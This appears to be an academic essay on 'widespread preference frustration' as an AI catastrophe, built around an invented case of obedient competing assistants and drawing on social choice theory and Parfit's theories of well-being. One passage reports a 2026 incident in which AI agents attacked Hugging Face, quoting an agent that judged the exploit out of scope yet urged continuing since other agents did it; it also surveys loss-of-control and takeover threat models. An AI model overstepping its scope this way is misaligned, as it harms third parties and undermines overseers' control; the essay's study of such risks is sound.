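# Widespread preference frustration as a distinct form of catastrophic AI outcome

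## The question and the terms it uses

Widespread preference frustration is a possible long-run result of artificial intelligence (AI) in which most people lastingly fail to get what they want on matters important to them. It is an unusual kind of catastrophic AI outcome because in principle it could happen without any AI system seizing power or disobeying an order. The invented example below illustrates the idea.

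### The obedient-assistants case

Suppose every adult in the world has an AI assistant. It does what its owner tells it, and the owner can switch it off at any time. The assistants compete on their owners' behalf for work, housing, school places and other people's attention. When a flat comes up for rent, ten thousand applications arrive within a minute, each written to suit that landlord. Parents have their assistants start a child's school file at birth because other parents do. Anyone may opt out, but the few who do lose flats and school places to people who don't.

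Output is far higher than today. Yet after fifty years, 80% of people would prefer a different arrangement with less of this competition, such as a cap on how many applications an assistant may send and a lottery for school places. They know the facts about both arrangements, including any output they would give up. The alternative is feasible, in that technology and resources would allow it. But jobs and customers cross borders, so if one state restricted its residents' assistants, those residents would lose out to people in other states. The change would need an agreement among states, and no state will move first.

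This is a collective trap, in which each party's best choice, given what the others do, produces a result that most of them rank below an available alternative. The details rule out easier explanations. The off switches work, so an escaped machine is not to blame, and output is high, so the problem is not ordinary poverty. People also know the facts about both arrangements, so nobody can say that they would change their minds if they understood more. They have an informed preference, which is what a person would prefer if they knew the relevant facts and reasoned well.

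None of this is evidence that such a world is likely. The case only fixes what the question is about.

### Preference, frustration and felt dissatisfaction

A preference is a person's ranking of one state of affairs above another, whether or not their choices reveal it. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a literature review, notes that AI researchers use the terms "values", "goals" and "preferences" interchangeably.

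The clause about choice matters, because economists and many AI researchers read preferences off behaviour and call the result "revealed preferences". Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, set out the model of choice that AI researchers most commonly use for this:

$$P(c) \propto \exp(\beta\, \mathbb{E}[U(c)])$$

The probability that a person makes choice *c* rises with that choice's expected utility *U*, and β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. The person chooses at random when β = 0 and almost always takes the best option when β is large. A researcher who observes enough choices can infer *U* from them.

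In the obedient-assistants case, an owner leaves the assistant on every morning. However often this is repeated, it shows only that the owner prefers having it on to having it off while everyone else's is on. It doesn't show how the owner ranks a world in which all the assistants compete less, because nobody ever gets to choose that. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) makes the general point that revealed preferences are reliable only for choices people meet in real life. For example, a commuter who would much rather take a bus may drive to work because her town has no buses, so her driving is not evidence that she likes the town's transport.

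A frustrated preference is one whose preferred state of affairs does not come about, whether or not the person notices. Felt dissatisfaction is a person's unhappiness with how things are. The two often go together, but either can occur alone. A woman asks her brother to keep their late father's letters; he throws them out and never tells her. Her preference is frustrated and she feels fine. A man wants a promotion, gets it, would still pick it over his old job, and is miserable in it. His preference between the two jobs is satisfied. (He presumably also has a preference for feeling better, and that one is frustrated, but it is a different preference.)

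So the obedient-assistants case does not yet establish how the 80% feel. They might be furious, or they might have stopped thinking about it. Gabriel calls the satisfaction of revealed preferences at most a very weak proxy for something like happiness or autonomy, and there is no obvious reason to expect frustration to be a better proxy for misery. Theories of welfare differ on whether a frustration that nobody feels makes a life go worse.

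Only avoidable frustration matters here, meaning frustration beyond the least that any feasible arrangement would leave, given that people want incompatible things. If two families want the same flat, one of them will have a frustrated preference under any arrangement, so that frustration is no argument against AI or anything else. In the case, the relevant preference is the one about the arrangement itself, and the avoidable frustration can be roughly counted. If the other 20% all prefer the world they have, the present arrangement frustrates 80 people in every hundred on this matter and the alternative would frustrate 20, so the avoidable frustration amounts to at least 60 people in every hundred. This count ignores how much each person cares, which could change the verdict considerably if the 20% care intensely.

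### What it means for an AI system to follow user intentions

User intentions are what the person directing an AI system means it to do, as distinct from the literal instruction. Gabriel recalls an agent trained to maximize its score in CoastRunners, a racing computer game. It went round in circles indefinitely, scoring highly but never finishing the race. An assistant that follows intentions avoids this kind of mistake. If its owner says "get me that flat, whatever it takes", it does not forge payslips, because it assumes the owner didn't mean that.

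A person's intentions also differ from their wider interests and from what other people want. As Gabriel points out, a person can intend something foolish or harmful, and a system that followed intentions perfectly would help with it. Bystanders are the people an assistant affects while acting for someone else. In the obedient-assistants case, every adult uses one assistant and is a bystander to billions of others.

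Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, notes that an "intention" may be an explicit instruction, a broader goal, an expected consequence, or an outcome that the user would have endorsed. Unless people specify which of these they mean before they know the outcome, they can later call almost any bad result "unintended" and therefore the machine's failure. In this case, the owner asked for the flat and meant to get it, and the assistant pursued it by the means the owner had in mind. Judged by intentions fixed in advance, the assistant did its job, though a critic could say that it failed its owner because nobody intended fifty years of escalating competition. Instead of alleging disobedience, a critic could make the more interesting complaint that a better assistant would have served something more than intentions.

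The usual picture of AI catastrophe involves systems departing from the tasks people give them, which never happens in the obedient-assistants case. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, observe that discussion of losing control of AI typically concerns takeover by capable systems whose goals diverge from ours. People give such a system a task, it pursues something else, and by the time they object they can no longer stop it. A milder, real case of systems exceeding their bounds occurred in 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, classed the attack as a "misalignment incident", where misalignment means the gap between what a system does and what people intend. Großmann quotes one agent's output, which described the exploit as outside the intended scope and then recommended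 continuing because other agents were doing it too.

### The three questions

Whether such a future is a catastrophe depends on whether frustrated preferences make lives worse, and on how bad and how lasting an outcome must be to count as one. Everyone in the case is alive, most people are richer than their grandparents, and they could in principle fix the problem next year. But over fifty years, four people in five have gone without the arrangement they want for a large part of their lives.

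Whether widespread preference frustration is distinct from loss of control depends largely on what people are supposed to control. The people in the story can direct, correct and stop every machine, but they cannot get the outcome they want. Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set goals and reliably achieve them. By that definition, the 80% have already lost some control, even though no AI system has gained it.

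In the story, widespread preference frustration does not require AI that disobeys its users, but this is an assumption. Whether real assistants could follow their users' intentions this faithfully and still produce the same result is partly an empirical question. If they could not, widespread preference frustration would be another symptom of badly aligned AI, and the remedy would be to align AI better.

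### Where the question comes from

The concern that a machine might carry out the wrong purpose is older than modern AI. Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, raised it in a lecture in December 1959 and then in the journal *Science*. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) starts from checkers programs that learned from past games and could beat their own programmers after ten to twenty hours of play. Wiener worried that a machine may act so fast that its owner understands too late what it is doing. If someone programs a bottle factory for maximum output, the owner may go bankrupt on unsaleable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. A military machine that trains on a war game with badly chosen rules for victory might win on points even though the country is destroyed.

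Wiener concluded that if people use a machine they cannot effectively interfere with once it has started, they had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

Considered individually, each machine in the obedient-assistants case passes that test. Its owner can interfere at any time and really does want the flat. But most of the owners don't want the combined result of everyone pursuing such purposes at once. Wiener's examples don't address this combined result because each involves one owner and one machine, or one country and one machine.

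Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, moved the discussion from purposes to preferences. In his book *Human Compatible* (2019) he proposed that a machine's only objective should be to realize human preferences as fully as possible, and that it should begin uncertain about what those preferences are and learn about them chiefly from human behaviour. *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* explains why the uncertainty matters through what Russell calls an assistance game. In the simplest version, a human and a robot act together. The human knows the payoffs, and the robot has to maximize them while still learning what they are. Because the robot is uncertain about the payoffs, it has no incentive to resist being switched off and may have some incentive to allow it, since the human's reaching for the switch is information about what the human wants.

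Under Russell's proposal, the assessment of this case depends on whose preferences the machine is meant to realize. Each assistant does well in every contest it enters if the preferences are its owner's, but the assistants together do badly if the preferences are everybody's, since 80% of people want an arrangement that never comes about. Russell acknowledges this gap and lists as unsolved how a machine should decide when its actions affect more than one person. One difficulty he names is that people have preferences about their standing relative to others. He also mentions that machines might change people's preferences to make them easier to satisfy.

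Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject preferences as the yardstick. They argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, often have no settled ranking between very different goods, and change their rankings with context. They would instead align each AI system with standards for its social role, negotiated by the people concerned. This is a serious objection to any plan for machines that maximize a single score of human satisfaction. It is a weaker objection to the question here, which assumes only that most people can compare two arrangements and say which they would rather live under. And if most people would reject the prevailing arrangement, that would count against the standards that produced it.

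Later authors took up the combined effects that Wiener's examples leave out. In *TASRA*, a classification of large-scale risks from AI, Critch and Russell (2023) say that most research on such risks had so far looked at a single misaligned system, and that Russell's own model of one human and one machine is not enough. Their real example is the "flash crash" of 2010, in which trading algorithms from many companies interacted and wiped more than a trillion dollars off the US stock market within minutes, before people stepped in and reversed the damage. In their fictional example, the "production web", companies automate because automated rivals undercut them. Life improves at first, but by the end the companies are using up farmland and drinking water and nobody can shut them down. The story is therefore one of loss of control, though the change is slow and the systems are obedient at first.

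The closest precedent for the obedient-assistants case is *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), a long study by Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, mostly at Google. They define an assistant as an artificial agent that plans and acts for a user in line with the user's expectations, and they warn that assistants which fail to coordinate could leave society with collective action problems. They add that cooperative assistants might instead find common ground that people had missed. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026), Willis, Zhao and colleagues likewise start from the concern that competent agents acting rationally for the people they represent can produce poor results for the group. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) makes the stronger claim that an individual may match a specification perfectly and still take part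 in collective dynamics that do harm.

Großmann states the claim most generally: alignment does not compose, meaning that a system can behave badly even if each of its parts behaves well. He also concedes that none of the experiments he cites on groups of agents shows that the individual agents were perfectly aligned to begin with. The logical case for the claim is therefore stronger than the empirical one.

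The question seems to have no settled name. Critch and Russell classify harm for which nobody is primarily responsible under "diffusion of responsibility". Großmann writes of emergent risk. Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, uses "polycrisis" for a related idea, in which several AI harms, such as disinformation and concentrated wealth, worsen one another until they cause or amount to a catastrophe. These labels mostly describe how a bad outcome comes about, whereas "widespread preference frustration" describes the condition people end up in, whatever the cause.

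## What makes frustration widespread and systematic

### Avoidable frustration

People want incompatible things, so the number of frustrated preferences shows little by itself. If a hundred people each want to be among the ten richest of the hundred, ninety will fail whether a free market, a lottery or a dictator distributes the wealth.

The avoidable part can be written as a formula. Let *F*(*x*) be the number of people whose preferences an arrangement *x* frustrates, and let *S* be the set of feasible arrangements. The avoidable frustration under *x* is then

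$$A(x) = F(x) - \min_{y \in S} F(y)$$

or the number frustrated now minus the smallest number that any feasible arrangement would leave frustrated.

If six out of ten people prefer the status quo and four prefer the only alternative, keeping the status quo frustrates four people. Switching would frustrate six, so four is the minimum and none of the frustration is avoidable. If eight of the ten prefer the alternative, switching would reduce the number of frustrated people from eight to two, so six cases of frustration are avoidable.

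"Feasible" here means possible with the technology and resources at hand. If it meant "likely to happen, given how everyone now behaves", frustration in a collective trap would never count as avoidable, because people won't leave the trap by acting one at a time.

### Anscombe's paradox

An obvious way to keep avoidable frustration low is to let the majority decide each question. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe showed in 1976 that this can leave most people frustrated on most questions. She called her paper "On Frustration of the Majority by Fulfilment of the Majority's Will". Baharav, Constantinescu and Wattenhofer (2025), in *Condorcet Winners and Anscombe's Paradox Under Weighted Binary Voting*, give an example with five voters and three separate issues:

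| | Issue 1 | Issue 2 | Issue 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | yes | no | no |
| Voter 2 | no | yes | no |
| Voter 3 | no | no | yes |
| Voter 4 | yes | yes | yes |
| Voter 5 | yes | yes | yes |

"Yes" wins every issue by three votes to two. Yet voters 1, 2 and 3 each lose two of the three issues, so most voters are on the losing side most of the time. Only six of the fifteen votes in the table are losing votes, but they all belong to these three voters, while voters 4 and 5 win every issue.

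Reversing all three results would make voters 1, 2 and 3 lose one issue each and voters 4 and 5 lose all three. The number of people who lose most issues would fall from three to two, but the number of losing votes would rise from six to nine. A mixed outcome, with "yes" on the first two issues and "no" on the third, would reduce the number of people who lose most issues to one, voter 3, who would lose all three.

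| Outcome | People who lose most issues | Losing votes |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, yes, yes | 3 | 6 |
| Yes, yes, no | 1 | 7 |
| No, no, no | 2 | 9 |

So the majority's choices leave no avoidable frustration if we count votes, but they leave two people out of five avoidably frustrated if we count people who lose most issues. We can't settle by arithmetic which count is right. Counting votes ignores who bears the losses. A headcount seems closer to what matters here, because the worry is about most people failing to get what they want. But it ignores how badly voter 3 does under the mixed outcome, so it needs a check on what happens to everyone else.

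The paradox requires closely contested issues. *Computing the Best Policy That Survives a Vote* (2023) credits Carl Wagner with the "Rule of 3/4": if the winning side averages at least three quarters of the votes across the issues, the paradox cannot occur. At most a quarter of all votes are then losing votes, and more than a quarter would be needed for more than half the voters to lose on more than half the issues. In the example, six of the fifteen votes (40%) are losing votes. The paradox also requires voters who disagree a lot. Laffond and Lainé found that it cannot occur if every pair of voters differs on less than about 41% of the issues.

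In the obedient-assistants case, 80% of people are on one side. If they could vote on the arrangement, they would win easily, and majorities of that size across several issues would rule out Anscombe's paradox. So unlike voters 1, 2 and 3, they are frustrated because nobody ever puts the arrangement to a vote that could change it.

### How much people care

Counting votes and counting people both treat every loss on an issue as equal, which is often wrong. Voters 1, 2 and 3 each win one issue. If each of them cares more about that issue than about the other two together, all five voters get most of what they care about, but if they hardly care about the issue they win, the result is worse than it looks in the table.

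Baharav and colleagues let voters attach weights to the issues. If everyone uses the same weights, there is always a package with majority support that agrees with the issue-by-issue winners on issues carrying more than half the total weight. If voters use even two different sets of weights, the guarantee fails, and every package with majority support can differ greatly from those winners.

Weights like these compare one person's concerns with each other. Deciding whether the 80% would gain more than the 20% would lose requires comparing gains and losses across different people. If each member of the 80% would gain one unit from the switch, the 20% would have to lose more than four units each, on average, for the switch to do more harm than good. This calculation is helpful if a unit means the same thing for different people, and economists have long disputed whether it can.

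Kenneth Arrow, the economist who founded modern social choice theory, wrote that it "seems to make no sense" to add one person's utility to another's, since each is a magnitude in a separate mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* traces his view to earlier economists such as Vilfredo Pareto and Lionel Robbins.

John Harsanyi, also an economist, took the opposite side in an essay that Sen and Williams reprinted in *Utilitarianism and beyond* (1982). He observed that people make such comparisons constantly, as when a family with one nut left at the end of a trip has to decide who needs it most. According to Harsanyi, we do this by imagining ourselves in the other person's place, with that person's tastes, upbringing and circumstances, and assuming that people react in much the same way once we allow for those differences. He conceded that no observation could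 test this assumption. But he argued that we also rely on it when we believe that other people are conscious, so it is illogical to reject it only when we make these comparisons.

The argument is only partly convincing, because I can believe that a stranger feels hunger without believing that the stranger's hunger is as strong as mine. But the case of the 80% and the 20% only requires judging whether one group cares more than four times as much as the other, and people already make rougher judgements than that when they decide who gets the last nut.

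Harsanyi also thought that people's willingness to take risks shows how much they care about something. If a man pays $5 for a one-in-a-thousand chance of $1,000, perhaps because he needs a deposit for a car, the prize is 200 times the stake but must matter to him at least 1,000 times as much. Critics replied that such choices reveal only an attitude to gambling. Even if Harsanyi is right, the man's choice shows only how much two things matter to him. We still need the untestable assumption to compare him with his neighbour, and the same is true if we use surveys or offers of payment.

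### What Arrow's theorem rules out

Arrow asked whether any procedure could turn people's individual rankings into one ranking for society. Majority voting can fail to do this with just three people and three arrangements. One person ranks them A, B, C; another ranks them B, C, A; the third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three people prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so majority voting produces a cycle instead of a ranking.

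The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) lists five conditions that a procedure might have to meet:

- It works whatever rankings people have.
- It always yields a ranking, possibly with ties, and never a circle.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the social ranking.
- No single person's strict preferences always prevail.
- The social ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.

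Arrow proved that with more than two options, no procedure meets all five conditions. Some writers conclude that "the will of the people" is incoherent. If they were right, it might seem equally incoherent to say that an arrangement frustrates most people.

That doesn't follow. "Eighty people in a hundred rank the alternative above what they have" describes individual rankings and doesn't require a social ranking. The theorem also doesn't apply here, because there are only two arrangements to compare.

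A third arrangement does cause trouble for the formula. Suppose there are now two alternatives to the status quo, a cap on applications and a total ban on assistants. Eight of the ten people rank the status quo last, but four of them prefer the cap and four prefer the ban. The other two like the status quo best. If people count as frustrated whenever they miss their first choice, the status quo frustrates eight and either alternative frustrates six, so only two people are avoidably frustrated. Before anyone thought of the ban, the figure was six. It fell without anyone's life improving because it depends on a third option, which the last of Arrow's conditions forbids.

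Comparing arrangements two at a time avoids this problem, since eight people out of ten still prefer the cap to the status quo. But in the circular example, two people out of three would prefer another arrangement whichever one they were in, so switching would not help. The alternative must therefore be one that a majority prefers to the status quo and that does not lose a majority comparison with any other feasible arrangement.

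Arrow's theorem can be avoided in some cases. Arrow allowed only rankings as inputs, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that procedures using grades can escape his result. The economist Amartya Sen extended the framework to include how much utility people get from each option. The question being decided can also limit the possible rankings. If the only question is how many applications an assistant may send, and everyone prefers limits closer to their own favourite, majority preferences will not cycle.

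### Which preferences count

Some preferences rest on mistakes. In *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, Harsanyi imagines Ron, who has pneumonia and asks for medicine B because he wrongly believes it works better than medicine A. His informed preference is for A. Replacing mistaken preferences with informed ones seems sensible in Ron's case. But as Harsanyi says, informed preferences are theoretical constructs that nobody can observe directly, so a government could claim that its unhappy citizens would be content if they understood more.

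Preferences about other people's lives raise a different problem. Sen and Williams describe Mr A, who doesn't want to read a certain book but wants even more for Ms B not to read it. Suppose Ms B would like to read it, but would like it even better if Mr A had to. If each decides only for themselves, she reads it and he doesn't, yet both would prefer that he read it and she didn't. By the formula, leaving them alone creates two avoidable frustrations. If we count only what each wants to read, it creates none.

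The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin wanted to ignore preferences of this kind altogether. As *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* (Chang, 2000) explains, Dworkin distinguished personal preferences, which concern one's own goods and opportunities, from external preferences, which concern other people's. A white applicant might want a law school to exclude black applicants because it improves his own chances, which is a personal preference, or because he despises them, which is an external one. Dworkin argued that counting external preferences is a form of double counting, because a person's prospects would then depend on how much others like or respect that person as well as on what others want for themselves.

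H.L.A. Hart, another legal philosopher, replied that leaving them out is undercounting, because it disregards part of what some people want. Chang agrees that the double-counting charge assumes what it needs to prove, though he keeps Dworkin's distinction for other reasons. Even with the distinction, some objectionable preferences still count, such as that of the applicant who wants segregation purely to improve his own chances.

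Harsanyi proposed a narrower exclusion, covering "sadism, envy, resentment, and malice". His reason, in the 1982 essay, was that goodwill towards one person cannot oblige anyone to help that person hurt somebody else. Some utilitarians would rather count all preferences. R.M. Hare argued that in real life the suffering of victims outweighs the pleasure of those who hate them. Chang answers that with enough haters and few victims, the pleasure must eventually outweigh the suffering.

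The exclusion matters even more when counting frustrated people than when summing utility, because a count ignores how badly each person is affected. If nine people want to drive out a tenth, letting the tenth stay frustrates nine people, while expelling the tenth frustrates one. The formula therefore counts eight avoidable frustrations if the tenth stays, however terrible the expulsion would be.

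Dworkin's wider exclusion goes too far for present purposes. Michael Winger, a reader of The New York Review of Books, objected that arguments for welfare programmes and charity depend on external preferences. Most of the things parents want for their children depend on them too. In the obedient-assistants case, a mother who wants her son to have a fair chance of a school place has a preference about someone else's opportunities, and discarding it would be odd. Harsanyi's narrower exclusion keeps her preference but drops that of a man who wants the cap only to see his successful neighbour fail.

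Excluding malicious preferences could still change the verdict. If more than 30 of the 80 people in every hundred who want the alternative wanted it out of malice, the rest of the 80 would no longer be a majority of the population. If more than 60 did, the alternative would frustrate more people whose preferences count than the present arrangement does, assuming none of the other 20 are malicious.

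### Whose preferences count

After fifty years, many of the people living under an arrangement will have been born after it began. They have preferences about it too, and there is no obvious reason to give them less weight than their parents. A measure of frustration should therefore cover the people alive at each date. It should also use the share of people who are frustrated instead of the total, because population growth alone could raise the total and make an arrangement look worse. Predicting what future people will want is harder, since the arrangement will partly shape their preferences.

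It is unsettled whether AI systems also have preferences that matter morally. Counting those preferences would be awkward because people can copy AI systems. If each copy counted as one person, a company could outweigh a country's population by running enough copies. The question here is what happens to people, so the count includes only people. If some AI systems do have such preferences, frustrating them could be a serious wrong that this count leaves out.

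### A working definition

Preference frustration is widespread when more than half the people living under an arrangement prefer the same feasible alternative, which would frustrate far fewer people. Their preferences must be informed, free of malice, and about something important to them, and the alternative must also compare well with the other feasible ones. The frustration is systematic when it results from how the arrangement works, so that it persists for years and individuals cannot end it by choosing differently.

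Frustration can be widespread without being systematic, as when a city chooses a bad design for its one stadium and most residents regret it. It can also be systematic but affect only a minority, as when six people outvote the same four on every question for ten years. A definition based on majorities leaves out this second kind of injustice, even though the four may well have a stronger complaint than the city's residents.

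The obedient-assistants case is constructed to meet most of the definition. The 80% are informed and care about homes and schools, and the alternative would frustrate far fewer people. The competition has lasted for decades, and nobody can escape it by opting out individually.

The story's least secure assumption is that the 80% all want the same package of caps and lotteries, and that no other feasible arrangement would beat it. In a real population, 80% might dislike the competition while 30% wanted a cap, 30% wanted a ban and 20% wanted the state to allocate flats. Whether their frustration was avoidable would then depend on how each group ranked the other groups' proposals, so knowing that most people disliked the present arrangement would not settle it.

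## Whether frustrated preferences make lives worse

The woman whose brother threw out their father's letters feels fine, because he never told her. Whether her life has still gone worse depends on what makes a life go well. So does whether the obedient assistants have made life worse for the 80%, who might be quite cheerful.

### The preference-satisfaction theory

According to the preference-satisfaction theory, a person's life goes well for them to the extent that their preferences are satisfied. The theory concerns what is good or bad for people in itself. A house fire, an example from Heathwood's *An Opinionated Guide to “What Makes Someone’s Life Go Best”* (2020), makes people worse off through its effects. The theory implies that a fire makes someone worse off only if those effects include frustrated preferences.

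The philosopher Derek Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone’s Life Go Best*, an appendix to his book *Reasons and Persons*, set out the versions that philosophers still discuss. He writes of desires, but we can treat a desire for something as a preference for having it over going without. The simplest version counts every preference a person has and adds up the results:

$$W = \sum_i w_i s_i$$

Here *w* is the strength of each preference, and *s* is +1 if the preferred state of affairs comes about and −1 if it doesn't. Suppose the woman's preference about the letters has strength 3, her preference for a promotion has strength 5, and she gets only the promotion. Her total is 2. With the letters it would have been 8, so the loss lowers her total by 6 even though she feels nothing.

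Assigning −1 to a frustrated preference is an extra assumption. Someone could assign 0 instead and treat frustration as the mere absence of a good. Mathison (2018) argues in *Asymmetries and Ill-Being* that an account of what makes lives go badly does not follow trivially from an account of what makes them go well. The choice between −1 and 0 often makes no difference when we compare two arrangements for the same people. The woman, for example, does better with the letters either way. The choice matters more when we ask whether a life is bad on balance, or whether it is good to create new people.

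The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* traces the popularity of the preference theory of well-being to economists, who found pleasure and pain hard to measure and turned to preferences because choices seemed to reveal them. That history explains the theory's success but gives little reason to think it true. The philosopher Peter Railton, whom Heathwood quotes, offers a better reason. He held that whatever is good for a person must have some connection with what that person would find attractive, at least if rational and aware. It would be odd to tell a man that his life is going very well if nothing in it appeals to him, or would appeal to him if he understood it better.

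Defenders of the theory count preferences across a whole life. If only present preferences counted, the theory would imply that a furious teenager who most wants to shoot himself to punish his mother would be best off doing so.

Preference theorists also have to decide which preferences count when a choice changes what the person wants. In Parfit's example, he stays at home to read *King Lear* and is glad he did, but if he had gone to a party, he would have been equally glad of that. If his gladness proved that he had chosen the better evening, each evening would have been better than the other. Parfit proposes comparing how strong his preferences would have been on each evening and how far each evening would have satisfied them.

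### The stranger on the train

Parfit imagines meeting a stranger who seems to have a fatal disease, and strongly wanting him to recover. They never meet again, and years later the stranger recovers without Parfit hearing of it. If satisfying any preference makes a person's life better, the recovery has made Parfit's life better. He finds this implausible, so he rejects the unrestricted version of the theory. James Griffin made the same objection more generally in *Well-Being*, arguing that people have desires about so much of the world that many of these desires concern things that never affect their own lives.

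Parfit repairs the theory by counting only preferences about one's own life, and he calls this version the Success Theory. Such a preference can count even if the person never learns whether it was fulfilled. Parfit imagines a father in exile who can never hear from his children. On this theory, it is not bad for the father if an avalanche kills one of them, strange as that sounds. But if the children's lives go wrong because he brought them up badly, his own life has gone worse, since he tried hard to be a good parent and failed. Parfit thinks this would hold even if the children's troubles began after the father's death, because death only makes it certain that he will never know.

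The repair also excludes some preferences whose satisfaction seems to benefit people. Many people care more about their football team than about most things in their own lives, and when the team wins, that seems good for them. On the Success Theory it isn't, because the preference is about the team. Heathwood finds this counterexample convincing and says the problem of remote desires still has no generally accepted solution.

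Counting only preferences about one's own life could change the verdict on the obedient assistants. A tenant who is tired of competing for every flat has a preference about his own life, but a retired homeowner who wants the cap on applications for the sake of young people she will never meet has a preference about other people's lives. If half of the 80% were like her, the present arrangement would still frustrate the preferences of 80 people in every hundred, but on the Success Theory it would make life worse for only 40 of them.

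### The drug that never runs out

Another of Parfit's cases tests whether we should add up individual preferences. He offers to inject you with an addictive drug. You will wake every morning with an intense desire for another dose, and the desire will become very painful if you don't satisfy it within an hour. He guarantees you a lifetime's supply. The injections themselves are neither pleasant nor painful.

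Most people would refuse the drug, and would regret the addiction if it were forced on them. Yet adding up satisfied preferences and subtracting frustrated ones favours taking it. Suppose your preference not to be an addict has strength 50 and each morning's desire for the drug has strength 5. Without the drug, your total is 50. With it, you start at −50 and gain 5 a day, so your total passes 50 on the twenty-first morning.

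Parfit shows that we can't discount every preference a person would rather not have, because someone in agony would rather not have the desire for it to stop, and that desire should count. He proposes counting only "global" preferences, which concern a part of one's life considered as a whole, or one's whole life. When you decide that you don't want to be an addict, you have already taken the morning cravings into account, so only that decision counts.

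Heathwood defends judging a life by adding up its satisfied and frustrated desires. He doubts that anyone could strongly want an injection, know it was happening, go on wanting it while it happened and get no pleasure from it. If the injections are pleasant, the habit looks much like a daily cup of coffee, and the wish to be rid of it resembles the guilty aversion to innocent pleasures that a strict religious upbringing can leave. He also finds Parfit's definition of a global preference too broad, since a person can consider one morning's injection as a whole.

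These are good objections to the example. But the defence commits Heathwood to saying that people can be better off with a habit they will always regret, if the cravings are strong enough and somebody keeps satisfying them. A person's considered view of how to live then becomes just one more preference that cravings can outweigh.

A second case supports the same conclusion. Parfit would rather have fifty superb years than an endless life that is barely worth living, although the endless life must eventually contain more total good. Heathwood replies that doubling the length of the superb life while making each year 95% as good seems to improve it, and so does each repetition of that step. After about ninety steps, each year is only 1% as good as at the start, yet if "better than" is transitive, the immensely long, dull life is better than the original fifty years. He accepts that conclusion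 and suggests that we are bad at imagining very long periods.

The dispute has practical consequences in the obedient-assistants case. An assistant satisfies its owner's preferences when it gets them a restaurant table, a window seat or the last concert ticket. Over fifty years, these satisfied preferences may add up to more than a single frustrated preference about the whole arrangement. If preferences about how one's life goes as a whole take priority, the frustrated one outweighs them. A defender of adding up could reach the same verdict by counting a lasting preference again for each day it persists. Heathwood argues similarly that anyone who spent the endless life wishing for the other one would accumulate a great deal of frustration.

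### The grass-counter

Philosophers usually move from actual to informed preferences because actual preferences can rest on mistakes or ignorance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an orphan raised in a monastery who can stay a monk or leave to become a cook or a gardener. He stays because he has no idea what the other two lives are like. If he would prefer gardening once he knew, the informed-preference view implies that his actual choice is a poor guide to what is good for him.

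However, moving him to the garden while he still wants to be a monk would satisfy none of his preferences. If the move benefits him anyway, the benefit comes from something other than preference satisfaction, and the theory now implies that some things are good for people whether or not they want them.

The political philosopher John Rawls gave the standard counterexample to the view that a person's life goes best when her informed preferences are satisfied. A brilliant mathematician knows all her options, including the useful results she could achieve, but most wants to count the blades of grass on various lawns. This view implies that counting grass is the best life for her.

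Some defenders accept this, as long as she is informed and has no neurosis. They must then also accept that a lifetime of undetected cruelty would be best for the man in an example of Parfit's, who most wants to cause as much pain as he can without being caught. They could give his wishes no weight in public decisions, but they would still have to admit that cruelty is good for him. Henry Sidgwick, the Victorian utilitarian, considered a version of the theory and rejected it for this sort of reason. He held that a person's good is what they would want if their desires were in harmony with reason. That handles the grass-counter, but it makes what is good for someone depend on reason rather than on their preferences.

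One reply is that no real person is like the grass-counter. Parfit thinks this reply is inadequate, because a theory of what makes lives go well should hold in imaginary cases too. That seems right as philosophy, but the reply has more force than he allows when the question is about AI and frustration, since the preferences at issue concern housing, schools and time with one's family. A theory that is wrong about the grass-counter may still be right about what people lose when they can't have these things.

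### The experience machine

The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that would give you, for the rest of your life, whatever experiences you thought most valuable. You would seem to write a great novel or bring about world peace, and you wouldn't know you were plugged in. Nozick thought it would be a big mistake to plug in.

His example is a problem for hedonism, the view that a life goes well to the extent that pleasure outweighs pain. The preference-satisfaction theory handles it more easily, because you want to write a novel and on the machine you don't write one. But this depends on the version of the theory. Parfit describes Preference-Hedonism, which counts only preferences about how one's own experiences feel. On this view, someone who hates being deceived is no worse off until they discover the deception, whereas on the Success Theory they are worse off as soon as it begins.

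Hedonists can reply that people get more pleasure if they don't aim at it directly, and so do well to believe that novels and friendships matter for their own sake. This belief would be useful even if it were false, which could explain why the experience machine repels us. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the strongest reply open to hedonists and warns against dismissing hedonism too quickly. But the reply requires hedonists to treat a very common conviction as a useful illusion, and a sceptic could try to dismiss the conviction that pleasure is good in the same way.

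The preference-satisfaction theory also has a problem with the experience machine. It implies that plugging in is good for anyone who understands exactly what the machine is and still wants to plug in. Anyone who thinks the machine would be bad for everybody needs a different theory.

### Two possible futures

Suppose that after fifty years of competing assistants, the 80% still prefer the alternative to what they have but are in good spirits. They enjoy their food and their friends, and they barely notice the contest for flats anymore. Now suppose instead that the states reached their agreement long ago. People got the caps and lotteries they wanted and would not go back, but most of them are lonely and unhappy.

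For a hedonist, the first future is the good one. Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, measured pleasures by their duration and intensity, so on his view it doesn't matter that the 80% want something else. John Stuart Mill added that some pleasures are better in kind than others. A follower of Mill could therefore object to the first future if the contest leaves time only for trivial amusements, but the objection would be to the quality of the amusements rather than to the frustrated preferences.

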